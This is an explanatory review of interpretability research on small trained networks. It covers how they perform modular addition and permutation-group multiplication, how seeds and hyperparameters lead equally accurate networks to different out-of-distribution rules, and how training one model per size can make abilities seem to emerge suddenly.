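McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks frequencies at random and weights them equally, the number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus n (O(log n)). With one choice of constants, log n frequencies (using the natural logarithm) have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of about 16% of the maximum score. That is about four frequencies for a modulus of 59, five for 113 and nine for 5,000. Nanda and colleagues found three to five in the five networks with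 their main settings. A logarithmic curve closely fitted McCracken and colleagues' own networks, which had moduli up to 4,999.

This agreement does not favour the new account over the Clock, because the calculation uses the Clock's formula for the logits. It also does not apply to one-layer networks without trainable embeddings, which use about n/2 frequencies. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer greatly reduces that number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

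### Tests across many settings

The main evidence for a shared algorithm comes from a large sweep by McCracken and colleagues. They trained multilayer perceptrons, constant-attention transformers and ordinary transformers, each with one to four layers. For each type and depth, they trained 1,600 networks, using ten random seeds for each combination of ten learning rates and 16 distinct weight decays.

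They then replaced each neuron in the first layer with a simple formula, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency. Most settings passed this demanding test, which required all ten networks in a setting to still score 100%. The test did not require the embeddings to look circular, so it avoids the legibility filter that removed so many of Zhong and colleagues' networks.

The team is less clear about how they treated failed runs. They describe the test as if each network scored 100% before the replacement, and don't explain what happened if one did not. A setting may therefore have failed because the formula did not fit, or because a network had never learned to add. In a separate experiment on width, they trained 500 networks of each type at each of four widths but saved only those that were at least 99.9999% accurate, and they don't report how many they discarded.

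Generalization was also fairly easy in these experiments, because the networks trained on 90% of the pairs. The results therefore provide good evidence about successful networks trained on plenty of data, but little about networks that barely generalized or failed.

The shared description is also less specific for deeper networks. In transformers, the simple formula was not enough after the first layer, so the team allowed it to include waves in a + b as well. A formula with more adjustable terms can fit more mechanisms, so passing the test is weaker evidence of which one a network uses. In another set of runs with 100,000 seeds, about a quarter of the networks contained neurons that combined several related frequencies, although removing these neurons from one example network hardly affected its accuracy.

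McCracken and colleagues also say they have explained the non-circular embeddings. They plotted pairs of principal components from a multilayer perceptron trained on addition modulo 91. Two components with the same frequency produced a circle, while two with different frequencies produced a looping curve. The loops in Zhong and colleagues' plots could therefore come from pairing components that belong to different circles.

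This explains the loops but not why networks failed the circularity filter. Circularity scores each component separately, so a network whose components were all clean waves of different frequencies would score 100%. A network fails only if at least one of its components is not a clean wave. This could happen even in a network with perfect circles, because principal component analysis does not reliably separate circles of about equal strength and may mix their waves in a single component. Testing the excluded networks one frequency at a time would show how many really lacked circles.

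### Does a shared description settle the disagreement?

McCracken and colleagues accept that two networks can follow the same general plan and differ in the details. They compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in several ways, and they describe the Clock and the Pizza as different ways to carry out the algorithm. If they are right, their result does not contradict the claim that networks learn different mechanisms, because their result is about the general plan and that claim is about the details.

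Which level matters depends on the question. The abstract account is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong first requires the details. Unlike a Clock, a Pizza should have the most trouble adding numbers that are nearly opposite on its remaining circles. Reusing the analysis of one network on another also requires knowing whether their details match.

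The abstract description excludes some networks, such as one that stores its answers as an unstructured list, which would stop working if its neurons were replaced by waves. But many different designs fit the description. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from cosine waves, square waves or both almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows without limit.

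### Do Clocks occur in trained networks?

Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the supposed Clocks and Pizzas are nearly the same even in their details, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The team grouped the neurons in each network by frequency and examined the values entering each group for all 3,481 pairs of inputs modulo 59. If attention had added the angles, as in the Clock, these values should form a circle, with each position depending only on a + b. If the network had added the two points instead, as in the Pizza, the values should fill a disc. The team tested the original Models A and B that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both models the values formed discs, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

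A theorem explains why, assuming that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. The group's values form a disc if the two waves are always aligned, or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if their alignments vary independently. A Clock's circle cannot appear in either case. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test supports this assumption, since most settings kept their perfect accuracy when the first layer consisted only of such waves.

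The team also checked where each neuron responded most strongly in 703 trained networks. (The main text gives this as the total for four types of network, but the appendix gives it as the number of each type.) In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked when a and b were close together, as expected if the values form a disc. The difference between the two kinds was small but statistically clear. Each kind was trained with a single combination of learning rate and weight decay, so the survey does not cover the range of settings that Zhong and colleagues tried.

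The networks' outputs differ more than their first layers do. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using every possible combination of inputs and answer, the scores of the two kinds of transformer overlapped. They describe the distance between the two as small in the text, but label it a "very strong difference" in a table. The difference in distance irrelevance was smaller. They also report in an appendix that some neurons in the ordinary transformers contain a wave in a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

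The two papers therefore measure partly different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues provide good evidence that attention in Model B does not produce a clean Clock before its output reaches the neurons. But Model B's logits depend much less on distance than Model A's, so the two networks must differ somewhere between the first layer's inputs and the final answer.

Their results also show that the measures used to sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas can misclassify a network. One of the four types of network has no attention and places the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of adding them. Its values form a torus, but both measures would classify it as a Clock because it has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. The same uncertainty applies to the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which were trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. Their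 distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and rule, well above Model B's 0.85. This is good evidence that none of them was a Pizza, but it does not show that they were Clocks.

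## Does one explanation cover every network that learns group multiplication?

Modular addition is one kind of group multiplication, and researchers have also disagreed about how networks perform other kinds. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network on the same task, and each gave a different explanation. The last team also measured how many of its networks the explanation covered.

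### Groups, representations and cosets

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Combining three elements in a given order produces the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

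The six permutations (rearrangements) of three objects form a group. Starting from 1 2 3, swapping the first and last objects gives 3 2 1, and then swapping the first two gives 2 3 1. The two swaps together therefore equal a third permutation. Doing them in the opposite order gives 3 1 2, so the order matters.

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p. Its identity is 0, the inverse of a is p − a (or 0 if a is 0), and the order in which two numbers are added doesn't matter. Mathematicians often call a group's combining rule multiplication, even when it is addition. The three teams worked mainly with S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Its multiplication table has 14,400 cells, and a network must fill in the hidden ones, as in modular addition.

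A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is the five-object version of the triangle.

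A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets are equal-sized blocks that together make up the whole group. The permutations of three objects that leave object 3 in last place form a subgroup with two members, 1 2 3 and 2 1 3. One set of cosets divides the six permutations by which object ends up last, and another divides them by where object 3 ends up.

### An algorithm based on matrices

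In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks multiply group elements by multiplying their matrices. To combine a and b, the network looks up their matrices and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies this matrix by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries to get the logit for c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition, this sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit, so adding by rotation is a special case.

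The team closely studied one network with 128 neurons, trained on 40% of the S₅ table. The sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and discarding the rest reduced the test error by 70%. The team could also recover the standard matrices for ab from the neurons' outputs. Removing that information raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

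The evidence about how the neurons multiply was weaker. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the method only for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, and expected neurons to multiply larger matrices in a similar way.

They then trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds, and two types of network on each of seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that all these networks used the matrix algorithm but with different representations. On S₅, most learned two, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. Three other representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The order of learning also varied, although the sign representation consistently came first on S₅. The closely studied network had therefore revealed only two of the six representations that a network might use.

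One part of this evidence covers only networks that trained successfully. The team repeated the S₅ experiment with between 32 and 256 neurons and found that smaller networks often failed to generalize. They report finding the algorithm consistently in "those that did generalize", but do not say how many failed. The networks that failed also learned the sign representation early on, so learning it does not explain success. Knowing the sign of the answer only narrows the possibilities from 120 to 60.

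### An algorithm based on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but argued instead that each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular coset.

Here is a smaller version of their example, with three objects. The network has to apply permutation b and then permutation a, and one neuron checks whether object 3 ends up last. It receives one number that depends on where b puts object 3, and another that depends on which place a moves to the end. The table shows the sum of the two numbers:

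| | b puts object 3 first (−1) | b puts object 3 in the middle (0) | b puts object 3 last (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a moves the first object to the end (+1)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a moves the middle object to the end (0)** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a leaves the last object at the end (−1)** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when object 3 ends up last. A positive sum activates the neuron, which raises the scores of all answers in which object 3 is not last. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs other neurons to cover those cases, such as one with the signs reversed. Five objects and five places give 25 object-place pairs, which together identify every permutation.

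Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. They analyzed only networks with perfect test accuracy, partly because such networks "have often formed clean generalizing circuits that are more easily interpreted". This filter probably removed very few networks, since they mention no failed runs and the 128 S₅ networks averaged 99.99% accuracy.

In the typical S₅ network, about four-fifths of the neurons received inputs that hardly varied within a coset. When the team removed every neuron that showed no sign of this coset pattern, 126 of the 128 networks lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98% accuracy.

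Much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm also fits the coset account. A network that counts how many cosets two permutations share produces logits that correlate with the diagonal sums, even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation.

They also found patterns that the matrix algorithm did not predict. Neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the answers, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation. Networks from different runs also sometimes learned circuits based on the same type of subgroup but with different representations. The matrix account would treat these as different circuits, although they behaved identically.

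Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks. For example, swapping the two inputs' embeddings destroyed accuracy, while replacing each neuron's output rule with an absolute value reduced the error. The results matched their predictions, but a later check showed that these tests could not distinguish networks that use cosets from networks that don't. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets (the approximate cosets in the account by McCracken and colleagues are not true ones). Every alteration still changed the error in the same direction as before.

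### How ρ-sets combine the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but missed how they fit together. Their explanation uses ρ-sets, where ρ (rho) stands for a representation. A ρ-set is a set of points that the representation's matrices move only onto one another. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection of the triangle moves each corner to a corner. For the standard representation of S₅, the simplest ρ-set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

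The numbers in the table above come from such a set. The triangle's corners can have positions 1, 0 and −1 when measured along a line parallel to one side. Each neuron compares two positions, and they match if the combined permutation moves one chosen corner to another. The whole mechanism needs a neuron for every pair of points, including each point paired with itself, and all the neurons have to measure along the same direction. If both conditions hold, the correct answer's lead over the others is the same for every input.

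This explains why both earlier accounts seemed right. The positions come from the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They also stay the same throughout a coset, as Stander and colleagues found, because every permutation in a coset moves the chosen corner to the same place.

It also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The six-dimensional representation, which none of the 50 networks learned, would need 400 neurons, but those networks had only 128.

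Recent theory supports the part of the explanation that concerns single neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an idealized form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a separate one). For groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, the paper also shows that each neuron settles on the representation that has an advantage in that neuron's random starting weights. This would help explain why the outcome depends on the seed. However, the proof assumes that neurons square their input and that the network trains on the full multiplication table, so it does not address which networks generalize to held-out pairs.

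### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They first built an idealized copy of the network that followed the explanation exactly, and calculated the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer in that copy. This lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so they only had to calculate it once. Then, for each pair, they calculated the most that the differences between the real network and the copy could reduce the lead.

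Suppose the correct answer for some pair leads by 10 in the copy. If the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also get the pair right. If they could reduce it by as much as 12, the network may still be right, but the proof cannot guarantee it. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead in the copy exceeds the largest possible reduction.

A wrong explanation can make this figure too low, but never higher than the true accuracy. The team's automatic method for labelling neurons was unreliable, so they ran it several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. Keeping the best attempt doesn't exaggerate the result here, as it often does elsewhere, because every attempt gives a valid minimum.

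With only 14,400 pairs, the team could also check each network directly. This took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. The proof was therefore mainly useful as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* describes this as a method for assessing explanations from any source, with a trade-off between a tight bound and a short proof.

The ρ-set proofs were fairly compact in the terms of *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), taking about a third as long as a direct check. Their tightness depended heavily on the network.

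### How many networks did the explanation cover?

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and direct checking gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half, it guaranteed nothing at all. The team also inspected the networks and judged that 55 fit the explanation and 45 did not. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 that fit and 50.4% for all 100, which means that the 45 others must have had bounds of about zero. The results therefore divide up as follows:

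| Does the network fit the ρ-set explanation? | Guaranteed accuracy | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least 95% | 45 |
| Yes | Below 95% | 10 |
| No | About 0% | 45 |

The explanation covers 45% of these successful networks if coverage requires a bound close to the true accuracy, or 55% if inspection is enough. Selecting only successful runs doesn't affect these figures, because essentially every run succeeded.

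The other 45 networks failed to fit the explanation in at least one of two ways. In some, the neurons did not all measure along the same direction. These networks had higher error and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full set of comparisons using fewer comparisons, but they do not fully understand how either kind of network produces correct answers.

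A low bound does not prove that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues also built proofs from the coset explanation, and these gave a bound of 0% for every network, even though all of them contained the coset pattern. The coset explanation does not specify many of the weights, so the researchers had to assume the worst case for them. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

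The explanation's coverage also depends on the group. By inspection, it fit 52% of 100 networks trained on S₄, the permutations of four objects, but only 22% of 100 trained on A₅, the even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the size of the group. Wu and colleagues say they focused on S₅ partly because its small ρ-sets made it convenient, so the 55% for S₅ comes from a favourable case. All 100 S₅ runs also used the same training pairs, and a different set might give a different percentage.

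The patterns that the two earlier teams had reported could not have revealed this division, because all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including the 45 that did not fit, had neurons that used a single representation and responded to cosets. The team discovered that its explanation was incomplete only when it tried to prove bounds for many networks and failed. If the team had studied only one of the 100 networks, chosen at random, it would have had a 55% chance of picking one that fit, and it could not have known that almost half of the others did not.

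## Does a perfect test score make runs comparable?

The networks that Wu and colleagues compared all gave the same answers, however differently they worked inside, because the task had few possible inputs and each network got all of them right. Most tasks have far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so a success filter usually relies on in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data. Two networks can both score 100% on such a test and still give opposite answers to out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or follow a different pattern.

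### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task in which they could measure this kind of disagreement. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and labels it true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing brackets. For a string of n symbols, the network could use either of two rules:

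- Counting rule: the label is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: the label is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) is at least c(j) at every position j.

The string `())(` separates them. It has two brackets of each kind, so it is true by the counting rule. But after the third symbol there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the second closing bracket has no partner and the string is false by the nesting rule. Here are four strings, with a third rule that turned up in some of the trained networks:

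| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Ordinary | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Ordinary | False | False | True |
| `())(` | New | True | False | True |
| `)()(` | New | True | False | False |

Every string in the training data and the ordinary test satisfies both the counting and nesting rules or neither, so a network can get them all right with either rule. The team also tested the trained networks on 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that always applies that rule gets 100% and one that always applies the counting rule gets 0%. A network that scores 0% has followed the counting rule perfectly, and nothing in the training data favored the nesting rule.

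### What 270 successful networks did with new strings

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. (An attention head is a unit that sets how much weight to give each earlier position in the input.) For each of these 18 combinations, they used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data, which makes 270 runs. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, so filtering for success at that level would have removed none of the variety that the team later found.

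When the team grouped the networks by their answers to the new strings, three clusters appeared. One followed the counting rule, one leaned towards the nesting rule, and a small one used the first-symbol rule, labelling a string true if it begins with an opening bracket. Depth had a large effect:

| Layers | Networks | Behaviour on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 72 count and 18 use the first symbol |
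| 2 | 90 | Most lean towards nesting, and 15 score at least 90% |
| 3 | 90 | 20 score below 10%, 13 score at least 90%, and the rest fall in between |

A researcher who trained only one-layer networks might conclude that transformers do not learn nesting, while one who trained only two-layer networks might conclude that they usually do. The number of heads made no significant difference. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. With all hyperparameters fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the data order could shift a network's score on new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

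All 18 first-symbol networks were among the 30 trained with one layer and no weight decay. They scored about 55% on the new strings, because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. On ordinary strings, the first-symbol shortcut alone would get all the true strings right but only half of the false ones, or 75% overall. These networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, so they must also contain a better procedure, which the shortcut overrides on the new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase, although the team could check individual answers only in the five saved copies of each network.

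The paper describes rule-following as categorical, not a matter of degree. This fits the one-layer networks well, but the deeper ones less so. By the paper's counts, about 130 of the 180 deeper networks scored between 10% and 90% on the new strings, so they applied neither rule consistently. Only three of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule on every new string.

Networks that ended up using nesting often started doing so long after they had learned to handle the ordinary strings. A researcher who stops each run as soon as it passes the ordinary test would therefore find fewer of these networks than one who keeps training.

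### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they could look inside a network as it processed ordinary strings and predict which rule it would follow on new ones. They examined how each head distributed its attention at the end of a string, where the network gives its answer.

A position is a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets up to that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if a single cutoff separates the attention it gives to violations from the attention it gives to all other positions. The team counted a head as hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. Nearly all hierarchical heads were either violation detectors, which always give more attention to violations, or sign-matching heads, which do so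 only if the last bracket is a violation and otherwise give more attention to the other positions.

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the deeper networks with at least one, 96% favoured nesting, meaning that they followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. That figure is less impressive for two-layer networks, because most of them favoured nesting anyway. The absence of such a head was a weaker clue, because 32% of the deeper networks that favoured nesting had none.

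The team also tested how well its predictors picked out the nesting networks among networks it had not used to build them. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis for the prediction | Settings similar to those already seen | A new combination of depth and weight decay |
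|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, the hyperparameters alone gave the best predictions. Prediction was probably easy there partly because one-layer networks never nest. With a new combination of settings, the hyperparameters were almost useless, but attention still helped. Attention also added information when settings were the same. In every group of deeper networks that shared a depth and weight decay but varied widely in behaviour, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

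### Why removing a head could strengthen the rule

A head can predict nesting without being the part of the network that carries it out. To test this, Li and colleagues flattened the attention in all heads at once, so that each position gave equal weight to every earlier one. This lowered the score on new strings in networks with violation detectors, as one would expect if those heads help the network nest, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Flattening one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

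The design of the new strings may explain this. They all end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore gives extra attention to positions where nothing is wrong, and flattening it returns some of that attention to the violations. Li and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common.

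This result depends on how the team sorted the heads. The team sorted them by their behaviour on new strings for the flattening experiment, but by their behaviour on ordinary strings for its main predictions. When the team sorted them by ordinary strings for the flattening experiment too, removing either type tended to lower the score. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. Heads sorted by new strings also predict nesting, so a head can still be a sign of a rule and work against it. But the finding does not apply to every head the team could have used to make a prediction in advance.

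Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only half a percentage point on average. The size of a network's drop in accuracy on these strings was only weakly correlated with the effect of flattening on new strings (correlation 0.24).

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a mechanism from one network. Suppose a researcher finds a sign-matching head in a two-layer network with perfect accuracy. The head responds to exactly the information that the nesting rule needs, so the researcher might take it for the nesting mechanism. But if the researcher removes the head and tests the network on ordinary strings, accuracy hardly changes, and the head looks unimportant. Li and colleagues could see that the head was a useful sign of nesting because they compared many networks. Testing strings on which the rules disagree also showed them that the head sometimes hindered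 nesting.

Evidence about what a component does can still help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a language model's answer would be correct. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, who were predicting which rule a whole network would follow rather than whether its outputs would be correct. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 larger image classifiers by comparing their internal circuits, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the classifiers' order by out-of-distribution accuracy.

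### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on a language task, using 79 much larger transformers (73 according to the main text), with about 19 million weights each. Each network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. In "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", the main auxiliary is also the first one, so the rules "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary" both give the right question. In "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules give the same question for all the ordinary sentences.

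All 79 networks had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences, but some mostly moved the first auxiliary and the rest mostly moved the main one. They had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds. The paper does not state whether the team also trained networks that fell short of perfect accuracy, so it is unclear whether a success filter removed any runs.

The team looked for heads in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of ordinary sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention just before the network began the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. The reported figures imply that about 45 of those 59 favoured the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Networks with the head were therefore more likely to favour that rule, but about two-thirds of all the networks did, so guessing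 the rule for every network would have been right almost as often as guessing it only for those with the head. This weak association is not surprising, because the main auxiliary in an ordinary sentence is also the first one, so a network that follows either rule could have a head that attends to it.

Removing these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. This result does not support the description in the paper's main text of the heads as part of how the networks carry out the rule. The heads did not hinder the rule either, so the reversal found with brackets may be specific to that task.

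The training procedure came from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which showed how much the choice of rule depends on the training data. The researchers used 50 seeds for each mixture of sentences, and every network reached 100% on the ordinary test. Some mixtures included both questions and statements that the network only had to copy. None of the 50 seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule when the statements had no clause in the middle, like "that can swim" in "The dog that can swim will bark", but the networks strongly favoured the rule when every statement had one.

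With some mixtures, a run could settle on either rule or keep swinging between them until training ended. The runs that settled finished near 0% or 100% on new sentences. Qin and colleagues point out that this division is clear only when they leave out the unstable runs, all of which had passed the ordinary test. Reporting only the stable runs would make the networks look more rule-governed than they usually are.

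The same gap between ordinary and new inputs appears in other toy tasks. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), transformers learned to do simple counting tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. Many seeds produced models that succeeded on ordinary inputs but did poorly on out-of-distribution ones.

### Earlier evidence from BERT

Researchers had already seen this in a language model trained on ordinary English. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did 100 separate training runs from the same copy of BERT, which Google had already trained on a large body of text. Each run trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the judgment.

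On the ordinary test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. The team then used sentences designed to catch networks that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, when guessing would give 50%. The spread was narrower for some sentence types. On passive sentences, none of the 100 networks scored above 4%, so testing any one of them would have shown that failure.

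Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same 100 networks. They mixed the weights of two networks, A and B, in different proportions and measured the loss, or error, of each mixture. If α is the share of A's weights, the barrier between the networks is the largest value, for any α from 0 to 1, of

loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × loss(A) + (1 − α) × loss(B)]

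If the barrier is low, the mixtures work about as well as the originals, so the two networks lie in the same region of low loss, while a high barrier means they lie in separate regions. The team grouped the networks by the highest barrier on any part of the line between each pair, and found one large cluster and another of 12 networks. The large cluster averaged 30% on sentences that mislead a network relying on shared words, and the small one averaged 10%.

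The two clusters also differed on the ordinary test, averaging 84.4% and 83.9%, but the gap was far too small for anyone to guess how differently the networks would treat new sentences. Juneja and colleagues followed networks during training on a second task, recognizing questions with the same meaning. Networks near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those near the smaller cluster's centre became more firmly separated, so longer training would probably not have brought them all together. However, when the team repeated the sentence-judgment experiment with RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer initial training, it found no clear clusters, and the networks did considerably better on the misleading sentences.

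## Does the problem extend to larger models?

RoBERTa's runs varied less than BERT's, so seeds might matter less in models with more training. This is hard to test on large language models because few groups can afford to train even ten of them from scratch. Researchers have instead trained hundreds of small models, restarted parts of larger ones, and studied the few model families that developers have released with several seeds.

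### How training one model per size can create a jump

Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly at a certain size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the suddenness could come from training only one model at each size. They trained small transformers, with 200 seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

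The smallest networks all failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. The share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common accuracy jumped sharply at one size.

Here is an invented example of how this can mislead. A failed run scores 0%, a successful run scores 90%, and two researchers each train one model per size:

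| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average over many runs | Researcher A's run | Researcher B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Researcher A sees a breakthrough at the third size, while researcher B sees an ability appear, vanish and return. With these shares, a researcher has about a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump and about a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as size increases. A researcher who trains only one model per size cannot see the steady rise in the average. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting weights.

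In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped abruptly and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. They chose these two as the most extreme cases, so the pair shows that both kinds of curve can occur but not how often.

Some of the suddenness was real. On the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on, but none could handle longer ones. A network therefore needs some minimum size to learn the skill, but the size at which most runs succeed can be well above that minimum.

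Other researchers have blamed sudden gains on all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the network's loss on the worst digit of each answer across all answers. This measure can change smoothly, but the runs still fell into two groups.

In the counting task, average accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the networks became wider. The runs that reached at least 50% accuracy kept improving throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs reached that threshold. Anyone who looked only at successful runs would have seen steady improvement and missed that training initially became less reliable as width increased.

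### Restarting part of a language model

To test a real language model without training it from scratch 80 times, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because the model had not relearned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

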